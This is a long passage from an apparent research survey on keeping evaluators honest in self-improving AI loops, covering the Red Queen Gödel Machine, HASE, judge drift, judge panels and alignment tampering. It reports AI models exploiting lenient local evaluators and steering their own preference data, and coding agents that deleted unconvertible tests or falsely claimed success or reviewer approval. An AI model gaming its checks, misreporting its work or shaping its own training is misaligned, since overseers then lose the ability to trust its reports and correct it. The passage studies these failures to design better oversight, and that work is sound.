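Most of this increase in error comes from giving the generator and the reward model different outcomes. If they shared everything except the sealed set, each would have 9,000 outcomes, and its error would increase by only 5% or 1%. A company with little data should therefore give up the sealed set last.

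Separating the generator's outcomes from the reward model's is more useful when the label errors are random than when they follow a pattern. Suppose the 10,000 outcomes include 200 random false passes caused by server crashes. After the division, about 120 are in the generator's data and 40 in the reward model's. These involve different programs, so the two models are less likely to learn the same mistakes. If the 200 false passes are instead all programs that drop the remainder, both models can still learn the same error from their separate data.

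The company also has to divide the outcomes by task. If it has eight attempts at each task and splits them at random, nearly identical programs will end up in both the training data and the sealed set. Keeping all attempts at a task together avoids this but makes the audit less precise. With 125 sealed tasks, eight attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the 1,000 outcomes provide about as much information as 222 independent ones. The margin of error for a 10% error rate grows from 1.9 percentage points to 3.9.

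Yang and Xu had a similar problem when they compared two versions of their improvement method. The newer version passed 63 more of 297 attempts on the evaluator set, but the attempts came from only three runs of each version. A test that compared whole runs gave a p-value of 0.15, which is weak evidence of a difference.

Stored outcomes also come from an old generator. The company can still use them to check whether a new reward model scores programs correctly, but to measure a new generator, it has to run that generator on the sealed tasks and verify the new programs. The seal should therefore cover the tasks and their tests as well as the stored programs.

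Finally, some of the audit's labels should come from another source. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 sealed programs pass the tests, and experts who make no mistakes review a random 200 of those 900. If they find 20 wrong, about 10% of the passes are false. Assuming the programs that failed really are faulty, the true accuracy is about 81%, with a margin of about 4 points. The estimate from the tests alone would have been 90%, with a margin of 1.9 points, which is too narrow to include the true accuracy.

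## Changing the evaluator in controlled steps

Dividing outcomes limits what each component learns from, but a company still has to decide when to change its evaluator. A fixed evaluator becomes outdated, but changing it constantly makes scores hard to compare. One compromise is to keep the evaluator fixed for a period and replace it only when outside evidence supports the change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine and HASE do this in different ways.

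### Freeze, challenge, replace, erase

Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to improve agents by rewriting their code and instructions. It keeps an archive of versions, each containing an agent that does the task, an evaluator, and a third agent that edits the code. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every agent's work until the epoch ends.
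2. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests these challengers on an anchor of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the frozen evaluator if it has a higher anchor score. A tie leaves the old evaluator in place.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

Verify by Doing also compares its current evaluator with a proposed one, but there a model picks the winner.

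The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate of an evaluator's true accuracy. If an evaluator gets S anchor items right and F wrong, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. An evaluator with 80 right out of 100 scores about 0.73. A challenger with 9 right out of 10 scores only 0.64, so a few lucky results are not enough to replace an established evaluator.

Erasing old scores keeps the search from mixing two standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of agent A's 20 programs, and a stricter replacement accepts 10 of another 20 from A and 12 of 20 from agent B. If the system kept all the scores, A would rank above B, with 70% accepted (28 of 40) against 60%. Under the new reviewer alone, B leads 60% to 50%.

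The system records which evaluators affected each score, so it can delete a reviewer's verdicts and keep the results of unit tests. It also keeps the agents' outputs, which the new evaluator re-scores only if the search returns to those agents. The system can replace the evaluator only at doubling intervals, so even re-scoring everything each time would take at most twice the search's evaluation budget.

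In a test without erasure, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents (the rank correlation between the old and new orders was at least 0.90). Erasure therefore gives the new evaluator more influence. The evidence that it produces better evaluators is weak, because the final reviewers' anchor accuracy was 95.0% with erasure and 92.9% without, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

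### What the replacement bound guarantees

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the anchor. The system may have only an estimate of it, perhaps because the evaluator has not yet judged every item. If every estimate is within η of the exact score and the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The new evaluator's estimated score is at least as high as the old one's, but the new estimate can be η too high and the old one η too low. The switch can therefore lower the exact score by up to 2η. Suppose η is 3 points, so the maximum loss is 6. An old evaluator with an exact score of 80 might have an estimate of 77, and a new one with an exact score of 75 might have an estimate of 78. The system would choose the new one and lose 5 points.

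If the system has the exact scores, η is 0 and every replacement raises Q. With estimated scores, losses can add up, and five replacements based on fresh estimates could in principle lower Q by 10η.

The cautious percentile makes η large when there are few results. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% that gets 8 out of 10 answers right has an anchor score of 0.53, so η is at least 27 points and the bound guarantees almost nothing. With 80 right out of 100, the gap between true accuracy and anchor score is about 7 points. Actual losses are probably much smaller than the bound, because evaluators tested on similar numbers of items receive similar penalties.

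A more basic limit is that Q measures performance only on the anchor. If the company's anchor contains only bills that divide evenly, even a perfect score gives no information about lost cents.

### Test results and model verdicts

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. The results rest on different kinds of judgment.

| Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine | What judged the result |
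|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE software tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% | The benchmark's tests |
| Polyglot programming tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% | The benchmark's tests |
| Generated research papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | Four model reviewers |
| Mean score of Olympiad proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three model graders |
| Accuracy of the paper reviewer | 88% | 80% | Accept-or-reject decisions on human-written papers |

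The DeepSWE result doesn't depend on a model judge, but it is based on only 28 held-out tasks and one search with each method. The percentages correspond to 23 and 21 solved tasks. The fixed-evaluator search also relied on tests alone, with no code reviewer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding a reviewer from the effect of changing it.

The reviewer's verdicts may not explain any of the gain. The system changed its code reviewer 11 times, but only three of those changes came before it created the winning coder. Every replacement reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search little information. The final reviewer was better at telling failing patches from passing ones. It accepted 19% of the failing patches and 47% of the passing ones, while earlier reviewers accepted 85% and 89% of the same patches.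 But it arrived after the winning coder had been created, so it could have affected only that coder's selection.

Shared code is another possible explanation. In this run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected either code shared by the coder and reviewer or the separate code of both. One early edit rebuilt the reviewer and gave the coder a new workflow. Trying to improve the reviewer may therefore have helped the coder directly.

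For the paper-writing result, each system wrote 100 papers, and four automated reviewers judged them. No human reviewer read them. The reviewers all ran on GPT-5.5, the model that had also written the papers, and differed only in their instructions and surrounding code, so they could easily prefer the same superficial features.

The most lenient reviewer accepted 86% of the best writer's papers, and the strictest accepted 5%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine itself, but the average over the other three still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. The best writer used about five times as much search as the fixed-evaluator writer, but another version reached 38.8% with nearly the same amount of search as the fixed-evaluator writer.

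The strictest reviewer may also have been unusually poorly suited to the search for the fixed-evaluator writer. It accepted only 1% of that writer's final papers. If acceptances were as rare during the search, most papers would have received the same verdict, leaving little basis for choosing between writers.

A separate experiment gives better evidence against freezing an evaluator permanently. With a fixed reviewer and a smaller model, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the search could no longer use its decisions to identify which changes helped.

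The proof scores also depend partly on a grader from the same search. Without that grader, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's prover averaged 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the fixed-evaluator prover and 4.08 for an existing hand-designed system. An experiment with another model tested the graders more directly by comparing their grades with human grades. The full procedure produced a grader that matched the human grades exactly on 67.3% of 548 proofs. A search that could edit the grader but kept its guiding evaluator fixed reached 65.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

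### An adversarial pool against self-preference

Language models often rate text from models like themselves too highly, a bias called *self-preference*. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64% to 86% of generated ones. An anchor of human-written papers can't detect this problem because it contains no generated papers.

Iacob and colleagues added an *adversarial pool*. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the generated papers that the old reviewer had accepted go into the pool. Later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. A challenger's score becomes

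½ × accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ × share of the pool it rejects,

where "accepted" and "rejected" are the known decisions on the human-written papers.

The next reviewer was much stricter. On 100 held-out human-written papers, half of which had been accepted, its acceptance rate fell from 42% to 32% and its accuracy from 84% to 80%. These figures imply that it accepted 31 of the 50 good papers, down from 38, and 1 of the 50 bad ones, down from 4. On these numbers, the first two parts of its score fell from 0.61 to 0.555, so it would have to reject at least 22 percentage points more of the pool to make up the difference.

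The stricter reviewer accepted 29% and 31% of the papers from the system's two selected writers, close to its 32% for human-written papers. It accepted 10% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator writer. Iacob and colleagues treat the similar rates for the selected writers and humans as evidence that they had corrected the bias, which assumes that the two groups' papers are equally good. Nobody checked whether they are.

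The formula also treats every generated paper in the pool as deserving rejection. If some were good, it rewards reviewers for wrongly failing them. The pool also changes after each replacement, so scores from different epochs measure slightly different things. The bound needs an extra term for the largest change the new pool causes in any evaluator's score.

### Editing an evaluator only after a contradiction

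HASE gives a model more direct control over its evaluator. Luo and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model write solutions and edit the *local evaluator* that scores them during training. A separate *real-world evaluator*, which the model can't edit, defines what counts as a valid solution. Training uses the local evaluator for frequent feedback and the real-world evaluator only at the end of each phase.

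If the two scores disagree, the solution goes into a *mismatch set*. The model's reward for editing the local evaluator is proportional to how much the edit improves agreement on that set. When there are no mismatches, evaluator edits earn no reward. Without this restriction, the model could raise its reward by making the evaluator more lenient.

In HASE, an edit made during an attempt stays temporary until a review at the end of the phase. The edit is accepted only if it resolves more mismatches and still handles a set of other cases correctly. In the toy model of shared bias, the company relaxed its tests whenever they disagreed with the reward model. HASE ignores such internal disagreements and requires contrary evidence from outside before an edit.

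In one experiment, the model had to pack circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps. The score was the sum of the circles' radii.

| Stage | Local evaluator | Local score | External score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exploit | Checks only that the numbers and radii are valid | 35.459643 | 0 |
| After the first repair | Also checks boundaries and overlaps, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ | 2.607072 | 2.607072 |
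| Second exploit | Same checks | Positive | 0 |
| After the second repair | Reduces the tolerance to 10⁻¹² | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

At first, the model could score highly with circles that overlapped or extended outside the square, because the evaluator checked for neither. The first repair added both checks but set the overlap tolerance too high. Two circles overlap when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii, but programs usually allow a tiny shortfall because computers round numbers. The task allowed a shortfall of 10⁻¹², and the repaired evaluator allowed ten thousand times as much.

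A later solution fell between these limits, so the local evaluator accepted it and the external one gave it 0. Luo and colleagues call this an exploit, but the model may have landed there by accident rather than by discovering the loose tolerance, because numerical optimisation routines often satisfy constraints only approximately. After the second repair, the two evaluators stayed in agreement, and the final score matched the best result from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.

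A second experiment separated repairing the evaluator from improving the generator. The task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Luo and colleagues deliberately left out the check that points lie inside the outer triangle. The model exploited the omission, scoring 0.027076 locally and 0 externally, and HASE then added the missing check. The best valid score levelled off at 0.021880 with the model's weights frozen, but reached 0.036082 with continued training.

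Luo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the mismatch set covers only the errors that past solutions have revealed. The final circle-packing validator printed in their paper checks positions, radii, boundaries and overlaps, but not the number of circles. Another part of the program may check the number. If none does, a generator could raise its score by adding circles, and the mismatch set would contain no example of this error until such a solution reached the external evaluator.

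The choice of solutions to check externally affects which evaluator errors the system finds. If 1% of solutions exploit a new gap in the local evaluator and the system checks 20 at random, it has only an 18% chance of finding one. Checking the highest-scoring solutions would expose inflated scores sooner, but it would seldom find good solutions that the local evaluator wrongly rejects.

These geometry problems also have an unusually reliable external evaluator, because a program can check a packing exactly. If the coding assistant's external tests used only even sums, as its local tests do, no mismatch would appear, so HASE would never repair the local tests.

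### Separating progress from evaluator drift

When a company changes its evaluator, it can measure how much of a score increase came from that change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), recommends saving old systems and scoring them with different versions of the evaluator under the same conditions. It also recommends comparing successive systems under one fixed evaluator.

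Suppose the coding assistant's score rises from 70 in June to 82 in July, but the evaluator changed too. The company runs both evaluators on saved output from both assistants:

| | June evaluator | July evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| June assistant | 70 | 79 |
| July assistant | 73 | 82 |

The June evaluator gives the July assistant 73, so 3 of the 12 points come from the assistant. The other 9 come from the evaluator, since the same July programs score 82 under its new version. In general,

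total change = (new system, old evaluator − old system, old evaluator) + (new system, new evaluator − new system, old evaluator).

Here the July evaluator also finds a 3-point improvement, from 79 to 82. If it had given the June assistant 74 instead, its scores would attribute 8 of the 12 points to the assistant and 4 to the change of evaluator, while the June evaluator's scores would still attribute 3 to the assistant and 9 to the change of evaluator. The company should then report all four scores, because the evaluators disagree about how much the assistant improved. The July evaluator might detect a real improvement that the June one misses, or it might favour the new assistant's style.

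Both evaluators could agree on the assistant's 3 points and still be wrong, because the gain could come from an exploit that works on both versions rather than from better programs. The 9 points could be a correction, if the June tests wrongly rejected programs that return 34, 33 and 33, or false passes, if the July tests started accepting programs that lose a cent.

Human checks can settle part of the question. Suppose there are 1,000 July programs, and the July evaluator passes 820 of them, including all 730 that the June evaluator passes. Experts could review the 90 programs on which the evaluators disagree to see which evaluator was right. They should also review a random sample of the 730 that both passed, because a bias shared by both evaluators would show up there.

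### When subtracting an average fails

After finding 9 points of evaluator drift, the company may not be able to correct it by subtracting 9 from all its new scores. Zhang and Yang (2026) show why in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had old and new versions of three model judges score the same machine-learning research proposals, so any change in the scores came from the judges, apart from random variation between runs.

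The table gives the average change in score, measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely scores usually vary. It also gives the turnover, which is the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed when the new version replaced the old one. The last column is this turnover minus the average turnover when the same version is run twice.

| Judge | Average change | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond repeat runs |
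|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma has the smallest average change but by far the largest turnover beyond that seen in repeat runs. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. Subtracting the average change from every score would leave both differences almost unchanged. A formula that uses only the old score cannot fully reproduce the new order, because proposals with equal old scores can have different new ones.

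The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed distinguished good proposals from bad ones in a separate test. It failed at turning its assessment into a score. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount can't fix this, because those proposals would still have identical scores.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. If only the average score has changed, the company can recalibrate the scores. If the ranking of items has changed, it should re-score the old items or keep the old judge. If the new judge does not separate good items from bad ones, the company should not use it. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of the data, so the exact values need more testing.

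A small anchor can also overstate or understate drift, because its items may not represent the work that the judge will score later. The new Gemma version looked 0.30 SD stricter on a constructed set but only 0.11 SD stricter on the wider pool. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the constructed set and 0.73 SD stricter on the pool.

### Detecting a change nobody announced

So far, the company has known when its evaluator changed. But a judge that runs on another company's servers may change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects such changes with a fixed set of items that humans have already scored. The current judge repeatedly re-scores these items, and a monitor tracks the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. The items and human scores never change, so a lasting shift in this difference must come from the judge.

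Repeating an ordinary statistical test on the difference would cause many false alarms, because each look at the data is another chance to find a pattern by luck. Such a test gave false alarms in 75% of Li's runs where nothing had changed. Li's method works like a sequence of fair bets against the claim that the judge has stayed the same. If the claim is true, the expected winnings are zero however often someone checks, so the probability of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1%. Li spreads a 10% false-alarm limit over ten such sequences, one for each direction of change on five scoring criteria.

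The size of the anchor greatly affected detection. With 200 items and one re-scoring for every five outputs monitored, the method detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs. With 50 items and one re-scoring for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, the larger set-up detected the same version change in 50 of 60 runs.

Li's method also has an alarm for falling scores on new outputs. If the anchor alarm sounds before this one or within a fixed period after it, the method attributes the fall to the judge. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, this rule correctly reported a judge change in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs, the system had also become worse, but the rule reports only the judge change when both alarms sound close together. A reported judge change therefore doesn't rule out a real decline in the system.

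The anchor alarm shows that the judge has changed, not that it has become less accurate, since a judge that moves closer to the human scores can also trigger it. Because the method tracks average differences, it could miss a judge that became stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work by equal amounts.

### Extending and protecting the anchor

The Red Queen Gödel Machine and HASE can correct only the errors that their outside evidence reveals. Iacob and colleagues note that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to the distinctions it already contains. Their adversarial pool extends the anchor to generated papers, but the labels for those papers are assumed. HASE uses the external evaluator to label the new cases it adds, which is safer when that evaluator is reliable.

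The company could extend its own anchor by adding bills that don't divide evenly, with shares that experts have checked. This would change the anchor score even if the evaluator stayed the same. If an evaluator gets all 100 old items right but only 10 of 50 new ones, its score falls from 100% to 73%. Following Gong and colleagues' advice to keep earlier references, the company can report the old and new items separately and see that the evaluator has not become worse at the original task.

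The survey also recommends that evaluator changes still require approval from an authority that those changes cannot alter or replace. For example, a coding assistant might propose a better test suite, but it should not be able to edit the anchor, its scoring program, or the rule for adopting the suite. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its scoring code outside the files that its agents can edit, and HASE uses a fixed program to review each proposed repair. These restrictions prevent an evaluator from approving its own replacement, but they do not help if the anchor's labels are wrong.

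## Judges from outside the loop

A company that doubts its own evaluator can have another model or organisation judge the same work. This helps if the new judge makes different mistakes or can inspect something the first could not.

### How much evidence a panel provides

Suppose n judges score the same program and the company averages their scores. Each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The error of the average then has variance

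(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With independent judges, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with ρ = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here. Two judges with ρ = 0.1 are worth 1.8, more than any number of judges with ρ = 0.6.

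The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate. If one judge's errors are typically twice as large as the other's, a plain average of the two is less accurate than the better judge alone, even when their errors are independent (the average's error variance is 1.25 times the better judge's).

Averaging also does not remove an error that all the judges share. If each score is the true quality plus a shared error b plus the judge's own error, the judges' own errors tend to cancel as the panel grows, but b does not shrink. The correlation may not reveal the shared error either. Suppose five judges score the coding assistant's programs out of 10. Their own errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but all five score any program that drops the remainder 2 points too high.

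| Programs that drop the remainder | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 4.3 | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 0.26 | 2.4 | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.7 | 1 point |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 2 points |

Correlation measures how errors vary together. Once every program has the fault, the shared error is constant, so the panel appears fully independent even though every score is 2 points too high. The panel also looks nearly independent at the start, when the fault is rare. A company that measures ρ on an early generator's programs may therefore learn little about how the panel will perform later.

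Measuring ρ also requires knowing which programs are actually correct, because accurate judges often agree even when their errors are unrelated. Two judges who are each right on 90% of programs, with unrelated errors, will agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 95%, they are both wrong on 7.5%, and the correlation of their errors is 0.72.

### Agreement, self-preference and preference leakage

Judges from different companies can agree almost completely on the labels that carry a bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each prompt and compared its rankings with those of two models from other developers. Kendall's τ was 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so the judges put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order. When GPT-4.1 had ranked an answer with a planted bias first and an answer without it last,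 Gemini agreed 99.8% of the time and Claude 99.4%. Without an answer key, these figures can't show whether the judges made the same errors. But replacing GPT-4.1 with either model would hardly have changed the labels that carried the bias.

Some evidence also suggests that adding judges does not always fill a gap in evaluation. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a study by Advani of agents that declared success after failing a task. No combination of five judges and five prompts detected these cases reliably.

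Self-preference gives a generator and its judge a more direct reason to share errors, and Iacob and colleagues tried to correct it in their paper reviewers. Park and Choi cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models can recognise their own text and that the models better at this favour their own text more strongly. Hiding the author's name from a judge is not enough, because the judge may recognise the style.

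Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem, because the two models may share training data. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favours a generator that learned from text written by the judge or by a related model. To measure it, a company could train two copies of a generator, one on text from model A and the other on text from model B, and have both models judge the same pairs of answers from the two copies. If A prefers the copy trained on its own text 60% of the time and B prefers that copy 45% of the time, the quality of the answers can't explain the 15-point difference. The difference could still reflect a general difference between A's and B's preferences, so the company should also compare their verdicts on answers from unrelated models.

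Leakage could have occurred in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the generator's training examples and GPT-4.1 judged the results. But leakage is unlikely to explain the rankings, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the good and the bad examples, and human raters showed a similar preference.

### Two judges in rubric-based training

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested whether two judges give a better training signal than one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A judge used the rubric to rate each answer. The judges and rubrics stayed fixed, so only the generator learned.

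The choice of judge made a large difference. The untrained model scored 25.7 out of 100 on HealthBench, and training it with each of five judges separately raised the score to between 29.6 and 33.9. Averaging two judges' ratings did not beat the best single judge, so Liu and colleagues developed RaRE, a method that changes the average in two ways.

First, RaRE gives more weight to confident judges. A judge assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 5, and RaRE computes the mean and variance of that distribution, then weights the mean by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, while another puts half on 1 and half on 5. The first judge has a variance of 0, so its weight is 1. The second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or about 3.8, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

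Second, RaRE ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly. In the medical experiments, if the judges' mean ratings of an answer differed by more than 1.2 points, that answer received the average reward of the other answers to the same question. This gave it an advantage of zero, so it had no direct effect on training.

| Training signal | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
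| Best of five single judges | 33.9 | 40.6 |
| Plain average of DeepSeek and Gemini | 30.7 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, with both changes (RaRE) | 36.4 | 41.2 |

The science result is not statistically significant across five training runs. The medical gain is larger, but its confidence interval accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs, which may be considerable. In a test with DeepSeek and Gemini, ignoring the 5% of answers with the most disagreement raised the score from 31.4 to 33.0, but ignoring only 2% lowered it to 27.3, a drop that is hard to explain by such a small change to the data. Liu and colleagues also chose the medical threshold using 1,000 HealthBench questions, apparently drawn from the same set they used for the final scores, so the questions used for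 tuning and testing were not fully separate.

GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, which could have favoured RaRE. When Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, RaRE still came first.

Liu and colleagues warn that RaRE does not remove biases that its judges share. For example, two judges that both overrate long answers will agree about them, and RaRE will keep those answers in training. In their experiments, training with any of the four single judges for which they report lengths raised the average answer length from the untrained model's 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini cut the average from 3,869 to 1,815 characters without lowering the score, so much of the extra text was probably unnecessary.

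They also warn that ignoring disagreements can discard a correct objection. If one judge rates a medical answer 2 because it omits a dangerous drug interaction and the other rates it 5, ignoring the disagreement means the generator gets no penalty for the omission.

### When an unbiased judge amplifies a bias

Hahm and colleagues used the term *alignment tampering* for a loop in which a model influences the preference data that will later train it. In their experiment, independent reward models amplified a bias that they did not have themselves.

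They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give two kinds of answers to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the topic. The other gave harmful instructions without mentioning "AI". The model used the word "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing "can you" and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Hahm and colleagues paired the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked to train a reward model. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

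When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the labels recorded only which answer was better, not why, and the reward model learned to favour the word, preferring the version with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs. Training the generator on this reward model raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to nearly 100%, and DPO on the same pairs had the same effect.

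As a possible remedy, Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that had not been trained on the tampered data. On pairs of similar answers, all four usually gave the version without "AI" the higher score. But among the generator's actual answers, those with "AI" scored higher on average.

| Reward model | Preferred the "AI" version of a similar pair | Average score of the generator's answers with "AI" | Average score without "AI" |
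|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

Each model uses its own scale. For Skywork-Reward, mentioning AI lowered the score by about 4.5 points when the answers were otherwise similar, but the generator's answers with "AI" scored 31 points higher overall because they were much better. For the other three models, the penalty for the word was between a quarter and a third of the overall difference. Hahm and colleagues measured the two effects on different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough, but the penalty was clearly too small to offset the difference in quality.

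Picking the highest-scoring of several answers therefore selected more answers containing "AI", and their share rose with the number of candidates under all four reward models. Even if the four models' errors had been completely independent, averaging their scores would still have favoured these answers, because the scores were largely right about quality and the generator had produced few or no good answers without the unwanted word.

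An independent judge could help if it had a better answer to choose from. If someone removed the irrelevant mentions of AI from a good answer and submitted both versions, all four reward models would usually pick the edited one. But the company would have to know which feature to remove. Hahm and colleagues also planted nine less obvious biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a wish to avoid being shut down. Selecting answers with reward models trained on the resulting preferences amplified all nine.

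The link between the bias and quality seems to cause the increase. Choosing the best of 16 raised the share of answers with "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good. The trigger phrase was not essential. In a version that mixed the two kinds of answers on all prompts, choosing the best of 16 raised the share from 45.4% to 97.2%.

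The reward model trained on the tampered data could also pass the bias to other generators. Training a separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards from this data raised its use of "AI" from 10.0% to 21.4%, although its own good answers were no more likely to contain the word. In another test, mixing in tampered pairs as 5% of an ordinary preference dataset was enough to amplify the bias during selection.

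Attempts to remove the bias usually reduced the gain in quality too. The following results are from training with three reward models designed to resist this kind of exploitation. Win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

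Repeatedly retraining the reward model on the latest generator's answers also reduced the bias, but only by the fifth round, and quality then improved more slowly. By then, both answers in most of the new pairs mentioned AI, so the pairs no longer taught the reward model to prefer the word.

Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect tampering by looking for two clusters of answers with different rewards. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. But 56% of the flagged prompts did not contain the trigger, so the test is better for screening a model than for identifying individual prompts.

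The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They used the four external reward models only to select answers, not to train a generator. Even so, the experiment shows that checking a judge for a bias on similar pairs does not establish what will happen when it chooses among a particular generator's answers.

### Evaluators that read the state of the world

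Judges that read only an agent's account of its work can also fail to notice that the agent left work undone. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A judge could detect the deletion by comparing the test files before and after, but not from the final message alone. Some agents also falsely claimed approval from review agents.

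Park and Choi asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated signups from four features: whether the site had a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent could not see this calculation or reach the network where the simulator ran. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it.

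Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger language model that read all the files, the proposed change and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions could reduce signups. The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. The site started with 33.3 signups on average.

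| Evaluator | Accepted changes that did not increase signups | Improvements rejected | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 44% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, so relying on its reports meant accepting every change. The stronger model did better, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that did not help. Its J, the share of good changes it accepted minus the share of bad ones, was only about 0.23. In one case, it approved a restyled page with a list of benefits as a clean improvement, and signups fell by 23. Its input showed that the page was larger, but not how much page size mattered to the simulated visitors.

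The zeros for the third evaluator are true by definition, because the same signup count decided which changes to accept and measured whether they helped. A control task tests the explanation more fairly. Park and Choi gave the agent five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a form with an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. With the evidence in front of it, the stronger model now made no errors, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report still achieved nothing.

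In another test, the evaluator used the signup count but told the agent only whether it had accepted the change. The final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better decisions about which changes to accept, rather than from giving the agent more information. With only three runs, though, there could still be a moderate difference between the two kinds of feedback.

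The study is a small pilot with one agent model, and its authors invented the rules for how visitors respond. Different rules would change the size of the gap. Park and Choi were partly motivated by a single uncontrolled case, a live web service where an agent judged its own progress for about six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, although independently recorded visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow.

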